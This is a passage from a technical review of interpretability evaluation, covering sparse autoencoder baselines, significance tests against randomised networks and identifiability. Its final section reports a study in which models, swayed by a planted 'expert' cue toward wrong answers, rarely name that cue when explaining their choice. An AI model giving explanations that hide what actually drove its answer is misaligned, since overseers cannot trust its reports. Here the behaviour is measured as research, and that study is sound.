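Here $W$ is the encoder, $D$ is the dictionary (also called the decoder), and $b$ and $c$ are learned offsets. The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily the loss penalises the total size of $z$ relative to the reconstruction error. Each feature has a row of $W$, which determines when it is active, and a column of $D$, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Newer designs control the number of active features more directly. TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$ for each token, BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature.

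Nothing in the loss refers to meaning. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, point out that nobody knows a network's true features, so the usual measures of quality are indirect. One of them is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average activations. Another is automatic interpretability scoring:

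1. Collect the passages of text in which a feature is most active.
2. Ask a language model to describe what they have in common.
3. Give a language model the description and some new passages, and ask it to predict where the feature is active.

The score is the accuracy or AUROC of the model's predictions. In "detection", the model judges whether each passage as a whole activates the feature. In "fuzzing", it judges whether the marked words in each passage are the ones that activate the feature.

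Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, object that such a score mixes the quality of the description with the quality of the feature. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varied the text corpus, the examples, the describing model and the wording, and concluded that these choices dominate the variation in scores. A feature can also score highly for trivial reasons. For example, a feature that is active exactly on the word "papers" is easy to describe, and even an untrained network can contain one.

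### Trained and random transformers

The first comparisons favoured sparse autoencoders. The forum post *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* found that learned features scored higher than random directions in the same network. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) extracted features from a one-layer transformer and found that the features' interpretability scores differed clearly between trained and random versions of the transformer.

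Larger models gave a different result. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, each in five versions. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token before the first layer.

| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
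|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | Pythia's own random start | Pythia's own random start |
| Re-randomised, with embeddings | Redrawn | Redrawn |
| Re-randomised, without embeddings | Trained | Redrawn |
| Noise control | Fresh Gaussian noise for every token | Trained |

The redrawn weights came from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each matrix. For each autoencoder, Heap and colleagues scored 100 randomly chosen features, mainly by fuzzing. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained version and all three random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. Explained variance in the random versions was broadly closer to the trained model's than to the control's.

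In the larger models, the total size of $z$ differed between the step-0 version and the others, perhaps because training changes the overall scale of the weights and the redrawn versions preserve the trained scale. Another standard metric measures how well the transformer still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its activations, but it is meaningless for a random transformer, which predicts text badly with or without the replacement.

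The gap in interpretability narrowed as model size increased, which fits the one-layer result. Larger models also had larger dictionaries, because each dictionary had 64 times as many features as the layer had activations. Heap and colleagues suggest that features in larger dictionaries are more specific and so easier to describe. But the metrics stayed stable when they varied the ratio of features to activations from 16 to 128 in a 160-million-parameter model, so dictionary size probably doesn't fully explain the narrowing.

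### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activate a feature. If $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its top examples, the token entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t.$$

A feature that is active only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that divides its activation evenly among eight tokens has 3 bits.

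In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random versions, entropy tended to be lower, and the features did not become more complex in later layers. One feature from layer 20 of a model whose weights were all redrawn at random activated most strongly on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model described this feature as representing nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

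The noise control's features had high entropy throughout, but they were active on many unrelated tokens and the descriptions predicted their activity badly. High entropy alone is therefore not a sign of abstraction. Only the trained transformer had features with both high entropy and high interpretability scores. The average score does not reveal these features, because simple single-token features score well in every version except the noise control.

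### Why a random network has structure

As in an untrained LSTM, a word such as "Stark" affects the activations of a random transformer in a consistent way, because each layer adds its output to a running total that starts with the word's fixed embedding. Each position in a text holds only one of roughly 50,000 possible tokens. The activations are therefore close to a sum of a few directions from a long list, which is the structure sparse autoencoders are designed for.

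Random weights do not destroy this structure. If $h = Fs + \varepsilon$, where $F$ holds the directions, $s$ is sparse and $\varepsilon$ is noise, then multiplying by a random matrix $M$ gives

$$Mh = (MF)s + M\varepsilon.$$

The same sparse $s$ still describes the data, although the directions have changed. Random nonlinear layers may also increase the sparsity. When Heap and colleagues passed pretrained word vectors through a small random network, autoencoders could reconstruct the outputs more sparsely than the inputs. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve the sparse structure of text or amplify it.

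The noise control keeps the trained weights but removes the structure of the text. Each occurrence of a word such as "Stark" gets an unrelated vector, so no feature can respond to the word consistently. Interpretability scores were near chance in this control, but good when the weights were random and each word kept the same vector. The scores therefore seem to depend much more on the text than on what the transformer learned.

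As with saliency maps, the random network is a valid negative control only for claims about what training produced, because "Stark" really is represented in that network. The noise control shows that the scoring procedure does not find good descriptions for everything. But noise lacks the regularity of words, which is the suspected source of error, so finding that the random versions are closer to the trained model than to noise is weak evidence that they come close to the trained model.

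### Recovering features that are known to exist

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with a positive control. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i.$$

Each $f_i$ is a random direction, $b_i$ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is the feature's strength. On average, 20 features were active at once. Each autoencoder was given the correct dictionary size and number of active features, and a feature counted as recovered if some dictionary column had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

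When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3, although it explained about 67% of the variance. In a more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, a design with nested dictionaries, all explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

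Part of the explanation is that, with the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations.

Good reconstruction also does not require the true directions. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest to any given vector typically has a cosine of about 1/3 with it. Subtracting the best multiple of that direction removes about 1/9 of the vector's squared length. Repeating this 20 times leaves about $(8/9)^{20}$, or 9%, of the original squared length. A careful search could therefore explain roughly 90% of the variance with 20 active directions unrelated to the true features.

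TopK's near-perfect score shows that the easier version of the task was solvable, so the other designs failed it because of their own limitations. The 7–9% figure is not an estimate for language models, because their features are unlikely to be independent random directions. TopK's advantage also did not carry over to real activations, where partly random versions of TopK remained competitive with the trained version.

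### Freezing part of the autoencoder

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines:

- The frozen decoder has random dictionary directions that never change.
- The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but only while its cosine with its random starting point stays at 0.8 or more.
- The frozen encoder has random rows in $W$, so training can adjust only the activation thresholds and the dictionary.

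They compared these with fully trained autoencoders on interpretability, reconstruction, sparse probing and causal editing. Sparse probing picks the single feature that best separates examples of a concept, such as positive and negative reviews, and fits a probe to it. Causal editing replaces some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it gives for people in Paris.

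The paper's abstract reports that the baselines match trained autoencoders, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. These figures do not all come from the same baseline. The soft-frozen decoder produced the interpretability score (0.88 in the body of the paper) and the editing score, while the frozen decoder produced the probing score. These are the results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active features:

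| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No baseline matches the trained autoencoder in every column. Korznikov and colleagues drew the directions of the frozen decoder in this table from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so the decoder is not purely random.

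### How much a frozen baseline can learn

The soft-frozen decoder has more freedom than a cosine of 0.8 suggests. Let $u$ be a column's random starting direction and $f$ a useful direction at right angles to it. The column

$$d = 0.8u + 0.6f$$

has length 1 and a cosine of exactly 0.8 with $u$, so the constraint allows it. Its cosine with $f$ is 0.6. By comparison, the best of 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.09 with $f$.

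Korznikov and colleagues calculate a probability below $10^{-315}$ that a given feature lies within the permitted range of any starting point. They conclude that the baseline is very unlikely to align with meaningful features. The calculation rules out a perfect match, but a column with a cosine of 0.6 can still represent a feature fairly well.

Their own test of tighter limits supports this objection. The last row is a frozen decoder with directions drawn uniformly, as for the soft-frozen ones:

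| Minimum cosine with the start | Largest share of a new direction | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that did nothing would score 0 on the first and about 1 on the second, for an average near 0.5. Above that baseline, the decoder with a limit of 0.95 keeps about four fifths of the trained autoencoder's advantage, and the fully frozen one keeps less than a third, so small movements away from the random start evidently matter a lot. In the other two layers tested, one in Gemma and one in Llama-3-8B, even the trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026),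 therefore treats layer 12 as the informative comparison.

Sparse probing shows no such trend. Probing and interpretability scores both use only $z$, which the encoder computes. These baselines froze the decoder but trained the encoder, so both scores measure a trained component.

The frozen encoder is the better control for interpretability and probing scores. Only about 30% of its features had interpretability scores above 0.7, whereas the trained autoencoder averaged 0.90. The frozen encoder's probing score of 0.64 is still well above the 0.50 expected from guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such results to dictionary size, since among tens of thousands of random features, some will correlate with any given concept.

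Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with frozen variants over three training runs each. The trained ones were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, so the statistics also don't support calling the scores a match. With so few runs, the lack of a significant difference in the remaining comparisons is not evidence that the scores are equal.

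Interpretability was measured in only one run. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeatedly evaluated one fixed autoencoder and estimated that two interpretability scores must differ by 0.016 before noise becomes an unlikely explanation. The 0.03 gap is larger than that, but Chanin's estimate comes from a different autoencoder and leaves out variation between training runs.

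A fair baseline should also match the trained autoencoder in other respects. Korznikov and colleagues matched the number of active features but could not match the reconstruction quality. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), autoencoders with random decoders had more active features than trained ones and worse reconstruction in every setting, so a difference between the two could come from the decoders, the number of active features or the reconstruction quality.

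### Failed metrics and failed autoencoders

If a nearly random autoencoder scores as well as a trained one, the score is not evidence that training found meaningful features, though the trained features may still be meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues therefore describe their findings as a critique of evaluation rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders. Only their synthetic test shows autoencoders failing to recover features that were present in the data.

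A metric tied to known facts can separate trained from random networks where interpretability scores do not. The survey by Shi and colleagues describes an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues on transformers that read chess moves. Autoencoder features from the trained transformer scored 0.85 for reconstructing the board, against 0.01 for those from a random transformer. The scores for classifying properties of the board with single features were 0.48 and 0.11. Linear probes on the trained transformer scored 0.98 on both measures, so the autoencoders had captured learned information but missed some of it. Recognizing a single token, which is enough for "Stark", helps little here because one move does not reveal the position of every piece.

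Even this metric needed a control, because it included pieces on their starting squares, which are easy to predict. In the first layer, where probes found little information about the board, the reconstruction score was still 0.52. It fell to 0.01 when the researchers excluded them.

Makelov and colleagues designed a stricter editing test for the indirect object identification task. It limits how many features an edit may change, because changing enough random features can produce the desired activations. According to the survey, a frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained dictionaries on this test.

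Some metrics have problems that no choice of baseline can fix. Chanin found that scores on two popular metrics got worse as autoencoders trained, and that one of these metrics ranked a perfect artificial dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), an untrained autoencoder scored higher than trained ones on another metric. Sparse probing did better in Chanin's tests, generally ranking artificial dictionaries by how well they had recovered the true directions. So a metric can be useful for comparing dictionaries even if a high score doesn't show that a particular dictionary is good.

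Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) suggest reproducibility as a further check. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations from different random starts, and counted a feature as reappearing in another autoencoder if that autoencoder had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, features reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. Directions that had stayed at their random starts would almost never match this closely, so training must have moved most features towards something in the data. Features that almost never reappeared had lower detection scores and were more often tied to surface patterns. Substrings were mentioned in 39% of their descriptions, against 11% for features that almost always reappeared.

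## A significance test against randomised networks, 2025–2026

Most comparisons with random networks so far have been informal. A researcher runs a method on one or a few random networks and judges whether the results look too similar to those from the trained network. Maxime Méloux and colleagues proposed a formal significance test in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (released December 2025, revised November 2026). The test is simple, but its p-value is easy to misread.

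### Computing the p-value

The null hypothesis is that the explanation could have come from a random computation. The test has four steps.

1. Choose a score $T$ for the explanation, such as a probe's accuracy, and compute it for the trained network. Call the result $T_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Build $B$ null models with the same architecture, for example by redrawing all the weights.
3. Run the whole method again on each null model, including any fitting or searching, and compute its score $T^{(b)}$.
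4. Count the null models that score at least as high as the trained network, and calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

Suppose a probe on the trained network is 81% accurate and there are 20 null models. Then $p$ is 3/21 (0.14) if two of the null models reach 81% or more, 2/21 (0.095) if one does, and 1/21 (0.048) if none does. The trained network therefore has to beat all 20 for the result to be significant at the 5% level.

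The added 1 counts the trained network. If that network were just another random draw, it would be equally likely to take any of the 21 ranks. Without the correction, a network that scores below one null model would get a p-value of 1/20 = 0.05 and count as significant. A random network ranks first or second 2/21 of the time, so the false positive rate would be 9.5% instead of 5%.

Méloux and colleagues write that with fully redrawn weights "no dead salmon artifacts can remain". That is too strong, because up to 5% of random networks would still pass at the 5% level. A researcher who tests twelve layers also has twelve chances of a false positive, which is the error the salmon study warned about. Dividing the 5% threshold by twelve gives 0.0042, and a $p$ that low requires at least 239 null models. A researcher can use fewer by making the best layer's score the test statistic and comparing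 it with the best layer's score in each null model, which requires only one test.

### Sentiment, parts of speech and places

Méloux and colleagues tried the test on three probing tasks, with 20 randomised models for each. The first task used 1,000 sentences from film reviews. They averaged BERT's activations over each sentence and trained linear probes to predict whether its sentiment was positive. Probes on every layer of the trained network did much better than chance. None did significantly better than probes on the randomised networks, although the gap grew in the later layers.

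One likely reason is that random layers preserve the identity of words, and words like "dreadful" reveal the sentiment. The result does not show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. With 20 null models, a layer misses significance if even one of them does at least as well, so the test could easily miss a modest real advantage, especially with only 1,000 sentences.

The second task was part-of-speech tagging, with one probe per layer and 500 sentences. Here BERT's middle layers did beat the randomised networks, but its other layers did not. Even the middle layers beat the randomised networks by much less than they beat a baseline that always guessed the most common tag.

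For the third task, the researchers trained probes to predict a place's latitude and longitude from Pythia-160m's activations on its name. They randomised only the transformer blocks, which process the token embeddings, and kept the trained embeddings. They scored each probe by its $R^2$, the share of the variation in the coordinates that it predicted. Probes on the embeddings alone did far better than guessing, and random blocks lowered the score. Probes on the trained blocks did slightly better than those on the random blocks, and by the final layers the difference was statistically clear, at about 25 standard deviations.

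A gap of 25 standard deviations can correspond to a small improvement in $R^2$. The standard deviation here measures how much the random networks' scores differ from one another, and random networks of the same size tend to score almost alike. The improvement in $R^2$ is therefore more useful to report than the number of standard deviations.

### What a small p-value leaves open

The null hypothesis, that the trained network is one more random draw, is already known to be false, because a trained BERT can fill in missing words and its randomised copies cannot. A small p-value therefore shows that training affects the score, but not that the mechanism the researcher has in mind exists, since training changes many things at once and any of them could have raised the score.

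For place coordinates, for example, Méloux and colleagues conclude that Pythia eventually learns to encode space beyond what is in its embeddings. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) used a stronger comparison on the same collection of places. Static word vectors, which record only which words tend to occur together, gave an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59 when averaged over a place's name. Llama-2-7B reached 0.88, so the language model had more information about where places are.

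Barenholtz then looked at what the extra information was. Guessing that each place is at the average position of places in its country gives an $R^2$ of about 0.96. Within countries, Llama-2's predictions correlated only 0.35 with the true latitude and 0.23 with the true longitude. After Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that linearly predicted the country, the probe's $R^2$ fell to 0.01 or less. So most of the model's advantage came from putting places in the right country, which it could learn from the words associated with each country, without anything like a map.

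Some of the gap also came from identifying which place a name refers to. Static vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places that share a name, reached 0.79 and matched the larger Pythia-2.8B. This comparison favours the static vectors, since the correct article is supplied for each place and the vectors were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the dataset. None of this rules out a map in Llama-2, whose predictions had a median error of about 760 km, against 2,450 km for the article vectors. But a p-value against random blocks would be tiny whether the model had learned a map or a list of countries.

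The same problem arises with sparse autoencoders. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) labelled each feature with the next token that was most overrepresented where the feature was active, and accepted the label if that token was more than four times as common there as elsewhere. This rule rejected all 16 null features, which included random directions and scrambled versions of real features. The study then took the 150 features with the most overrepresented tokens from each of four Pythia layers and removed each feature's contribution from the activations. If the label described the feature's role, removing the feature should have made the model worse at predicting that token in particular.

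The predicted effect appeared in 45% of the 405 features with a usable comparison and in 0.5% of control features with similar activity. Labelled features were therefore about 90 times as likely as controls to show the effect, so the label is informative. But more than half of the labelled features did not show it, even though they had passed a test that rejected every null feature. The share with the effect varied from 24% to 58% between layers. Some effects may have been too small for the ablation to detect, so 45% could be an underestimate.

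Even a causal score does not identify a mechanism. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a component's causal relevance (changing it affects the output) from its causal role (what it computes). In the paper's zebra finch example, briefly silencing one song region of the brain disrupts singing at once, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. The brief silencing had disturbed other regions downstream, so its effect did not measure what the silenced region does. A test comparing that effect with the effect of silencing random tissue would presumably still have given a very small p-value.

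### Choosing what to randomise

Neuroscientists have had a similar debate about brain networks. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* argues that many studies test speculative new models against weak null models, whereas science progresses by testing against increasingly strong rival models. *Null models in network neuroscience* describes a range from liberal null models, which preserve few properties of the real network, to conservative ones, which preserve many. The more properties a null model preserves, the more specific the conclusion researchers can draw from rejecting it.

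Méloux and colleagues list full randomisation, random rotations of the activations and shuffled labels as possible null models, and their Pythia experiment used random blocks with trained embeddings. A partly trained checkpoint, which is a copy of the network saved during training, is another option. Excluding shuffled labels, which leave the network alone, the choices compare as follows:

| Null model | What it preserves | What a higher score in the trained network shows |
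|---|---|---|
| All weights redrawn | Architecture and input data | Training raised the score somehow |
| Blocks redrawn, embeddings kept | Also what training put into the token embeddings | Training the blocks raised the score |
| Activations randomly rotated | All distances and angles between activations | The result depends on individual units |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Everything learned up to that point | Later training raised the score |

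BERT's sentiment result and Pythia's place result therefore measure different things. If Méloux and colleagues had redrawn Pythia's embeddings too, the null models would have lost the word associations in the trained embeddings, and the trained network's advantage would probably have looked much larger.

Rotations do not work as null models for linear probes. If a probe computes $w \cdot h$ from the activations $h$, and a rotation $R$ turns them into $Rh$, then a probe with weights $Rw$ gives the same answers, because $(Rw)\cdot(Rh) = w \cdot h$. The usual penalty on large weights makes no difference, because $Rw$ has the same length as $w$. Every null model therefore scores the same as the trained network, and $p = 1$ however much the network has learned. A rotation is a sensible null model for the claim that one unit detects dogs, since it mixes that unit with all the others.

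A related problem affects comparisons between two networks. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar two sets of activations are, but it doesn't depend on the proposed mapping between them. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, randomly rotating a mapping between language models lowered its $R^2$ to about −0.96 but left CKA unchanged. A rule that accepted a mapping if either measure was above 0.5 accepted 12 of 20 null mappings. Another test disturbed one model's activations, carried the disturbance through the mapping and compared the effects on both models' outputs. It rejected all the null mappings and accepted the four genuine ones.

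Checkpoints from earlier in training can rule out explanations that random weights cannot. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) summarises work showing that language models first match the frequencies of single words, then of pairs, then of triples. A checkpoint from the end of the word-pair stage would preserve simple word associations, so a later model that beat it must have learned something more. The paper also discusses units in image networks that respond to only one class. These seemed a promising way to understand the networks until other researchers found that they harmed performance and were left over from early training. Comparing the finished network with a random one could not have revealed their origin in early training.

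Checkpoints are hard to use as null models because the test needs many of them, and one training run supplies only one at each stage. Neighbouring checkpoints from the same run have similar weights, so treating twenty of them as independent draws would make the p-value invalid. A proper test would require repeated training runs, which are expensive for large models.

The test's third step causes a further problem for circuits, because Méloux and colleagues score each null explanation against the null model it came from. This works for probes, whose labels come from outside the network. But a random network may give nearly the same output for every prompt, in which case almost any circuit reproduces its behaviour and scores very well. A correct circuit in a trained network could then fail the test. When Conmy and colleagues used reset networks, they avoided this problem by scoring every circuit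 against the trained network's output.

### Four ways to fail

Méloux and colleagues do not regard significance testing as a complete solution. They describe an explanation as a simplified model of the network, chosen from a set of candidates $\mathcal{E}$ because it answers certain questions well. A question $q$ might be what the network outputs for a given input, or what it would output if one unit were set to zero. If $\mu$ is the distribution of questions and $D$ measures the error between the network's answer $q(\mathfrak{C})$ and the explanation's answer $S_e(q)$, the best explanation is the one with the lowest average error:

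$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}), S_e(q)\big)\big].$$

Several familiar scores fit this description. For example, if the questions are activation swaps and each wrong answer counts as an error of 1, then $1 - L_\mu$ is interchange intervention accuracy.

The revised paper distinguishes four types of failure:

- Estimation error comes from using too few inputs or interventions, and more data reduces it.
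- Misspecification means that no candidate in $\mathcal{E}$ describes the network well, as when a researcher fits a straight line to days of the week that the network arranges in a circle.
- Non-identifiability means that several candidates have the same lowest error, so even unlimited data of the same kind cannot separate them.
- A mismatch between estimand and claim means that the method correctly measures one quantity and the researcher draws a conclusion about another, such as inferring from a probe's accuracy that the network uses a property.

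The paper's first version called non-identifiability the common root of the field's problems. The revision attributes many of them to it, alongside the other three types. The more cautious wording is better supported. In the sentiment experiment, the probe's accuracy on a random BERT was unambiguous. It would be a mistake to conclude from a similar accuracy on the trained BERT that training had produced it. That mistake is a mismatch between the measurement and the claim.

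### Two pathways, five explanations

Non-identifiability explains why a significant result can still be wrong. Méloux and colleagues illustrate this with their two-unit network, in which A and B both copy the input bit X, and the output Y is 1 if either unit is 1. A and B are always equal on ordinary inputs, so the rules "Y = A", "Y = B", "Y = A or B", "Y = A and B" and "Y = X, whatever A and B are" all predict every output correctly. There are only two ordinary inputs, so collecting more data of this kind cannot distinguish the rules.

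They prove that adding interventions on single components makes the explanation identifiable in this example. Working through the four possible interventions shows how:

| Rule | X = 1, A set to 0 | X = 1, B set to 0 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's actual output | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y = A or B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y = A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Y = B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
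| Y = A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y = X | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Setting units to zero eliminates three of the five rules but leaves "Y = X", under which neither unit matters. Setting units to 1 eliminates that rule too. The researcher needed different interventions, not more data or a lower p-value. A significance test on ordinary inputs could give "Y = A" and "Y = B" the same lowest possible p-value, although both are wrong.

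The same reasoning applies to methods that measure a single component's effect. Méloux and colleagues point out that the size of the effect is identifiable, because the researcher has specified both the network and the intervention. But whether the mechanism is located in that component is not identifiable, because another component might be able to perform the same function.

Asking more varied questions distinguishes between more explanations but requires more experiments. Restricting the set of candidates also helps, but it may exclude the right one. If several explanations still fit, Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report all of them, either as a confidence set or as a probability distribution over explanations. This would be straightforward for the five rules above. For a language model with tens of thousands of edges, nobody can list all the circuits that fit, so a researcher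 might only be able to report how much the circuits found in repeated searches differ.

### Objections to statistical reform

Méloux and colleagues accept the view, held by some philosophers and researchers, that a network has no single correct explanation because different people need explanations for different purposes. They leave the choice of questions, candidates and error measure to the researcher, but argue that once these are fixed, which explanation fits best is an objective matter. This is a good reply to the objection that using statistical tests to look for the best explanation is dogmatic or pointless. It helps less when two researchers disagree about which questions matter, although they would at least know what they disagree about.

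*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) presents a view similar to that of Méloux and colleagues, but less demanding. It treats explanations as statistics that summarise a complicated function, much as an average summarises a list of numbers. On this view, a saliency map of a random network need not be an error, since it can accurately summarise a useless function, and the remedy is to say clearly what the summary measures. Méloux and colleagues also want the question stated clearly. They mainly add that an explanation based on a limited sample of inputs and interventions is an estimate, and should come with a measure of uncertainty.

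A more practical objection is that an explanation can be useful without being uniquely correct. A probe that reliably detects vulnerable code is valuable even if many other directions would work as well. The framework can accommodate this, because the researcher can limit the questions to how well the probe predicts on new inputs. The researcher should then compare the probe with other ways of detecting vulnerable code, rather than with a random network. An accurate explanation may also be too complicated to follow, so Méloux and colleagues suggest choosing candidates that people can simulate in their heads.

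Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues diagnose the field's trouble differently in *Position*, arguing that explanations rarely influence real work and that researchers have not established how to build them into systems people use, which better p-values would not solve. Biderman and colleagues object to the focus on finished models and want researchers to explain why training produces a mechanism and to predict when it will appear. But they cite the results on random networks as evidence that researchers need to separate patterns in the data from the model's own computation, so their proposal complements the test more than it competes with it.

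Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten papers that made causal claims and found that none had a section on the assumptions needed to identify the cause. A second audit, in which two people coded 30 papers, also found none, though a paper might state its assumptions elsewhere. Papers often presented a good faithfulness or ablation score as support for a causal claim without explaining why it would support the claim, although the counts depended on the coding rules. Lin and Liu ask researchers to list their assumptions, test at least one and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed.

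*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) used language models to rate whether 186 claims went further than their evidence, for example by claiming causation from a probe alone. GPT-5.2 rated about half of the claims as going too far, and DeepSeek-V3 about a third. The ratings agreed only moderately, so these figures are rough, but overclaiming seems to be common. The paper recommends naming the set of explanations that the evidence cannot tell apart. For the two-pathway network on ordinary inputs, that would mean reporting all five rules.

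*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls for corrections for multiple testing when researchers screen thousands of neurons, and for a measure, similar to $R^2$, of how much of a model's behaviour a circuit explains. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a platform for replications and partial results that do not fit into papers, where reviewers could track which claims depend on which arguments. Such a record would also show how many layers, models and null models a researcher had tried before reporting a significant result, which readers cannot tell from a p-value alone.

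## Controls that remove only the variable under test, 2026

Beating random networks is weak evidence about any single variable. A more specific negative control runs the same method on the same trained network and removes only the identity of the variable being tested. Eftekharizadeh (2026) built such controls in *What Would Falsify It?* to study whether a language model uses what caused its answer when it explains that answer.

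### A cause that explanations leave out

Eftekharizadeh added a sentence before each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions: "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)." X was always a wrong option. Without the sentence, the models chose X about 22% of the time. Adding the sentence raised that rate by 68 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 64 for Llama-3.2-3B and 65 for Qwen3-8B. Eftekharizadeh then used a second prompt to ask why the model had chosen X. Only 1.8%, 0.4% and 6.4% of the explanations, respectively, attributed the answer to the expert.

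The model may be inventing a justification from the answer alone, or the expert's opinion may shape the explanation without appearing in it. The text of the explanations cannot settle this, so Eftekharizadeh intervened on the activations. The prompt always stated that the model had answered X, while the expert named either X or a second wrong option, X′. If the explanation depends on which option the expert named, replacing the internal trace of X with that of X′ should shift the explanation towards the one the model would give if the expert had named X′. The measure of this shift is

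$$\Delta = \frac{(p^* - p)\cdot u}{(p' - p)\cdot u}, \qquad u = \log p' - \log p,$$

where $p$ holds the probabilities of each possible first word of the explanation, $p^*$ the probabilities after the intervention, and $p'$ the probabilities when the expert names X′. A value of 1 means that the intervention did as much as changing the expert's sentence.

### Three kinds of evidence and their controls

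Researchers often support a causal claim by showing that a few components account for most of an effect. As with circuits, these components should be compared with others of the same kind, in the same layers and of equal general importance. Eftekharizadeh recommends this control but matched only layer and kind in the experiment. In Qwen3-1.7B, the top 24 components recovered 2.42 times as much of the effect on the explanation as random ones did. On a second set of questions, the ratio was 1.85, below the preset minimum of 2.

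As a positive control, Eftekharizadeh had applied the method to the model's answers, using a different cue. The top 24 of 476 components recovered 91% of the effect, 2.85 times as much as random components. But the ratio fell to 1.28 when the score covered the whole sequence instead of one position, and a single random component then reproduced 104% of the effect.

Another kind of evidence comes from copying activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produces the explanation. Any foreign activations might disturb the explanation, so the control uses a donor run in which the expert named a different option. The two donors split the effect into a generic part $G$ and a part $C$ that depends on which option the expert named:

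$$G = \frac{\Delta_X + \Delta_{X'}}{2}, \qquad C = \frac{\Delta_{X'} - \Delta_X}{2}.$$

At first, donors with X and X′ gave effects of 0.194 and 0.189, so $G$ was about 0.19 and $C$ was almost zero. Eftekharizadeh traced the generic effect to misaligned positions, which had put activations from the expert's sentence onto words of the question. The corrected version used a neutral sentence of the same length, in which the expert reached no conclusion. $G$ and $C$ were then both indistinguishable from zero, although a specific effect of up to about 2% remained possible. In a sham version where the expert recommended a nonexistent option, $G$ was −0.053 and $C$ was still near zero. Reporting only the total effect would have made this look like a successful transfer of the expert's opinion.

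*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) copies activations representing a survey respondent's demographic group. Its controls are donors from other groups and a donor with its 128 numbers shuffled. Shuffling preserves the norm but may create an activation unlike any the network normally produces, so the donors from other groups are probably the closer match.

The third kind of evidence is a direction that predicts the variable. Eftekharizadeh modelled the activations for question $i$ and named option $c$ as

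$$h_{ic} = \alpha_i + \beta_c + \varepsilon_{ic}.$$

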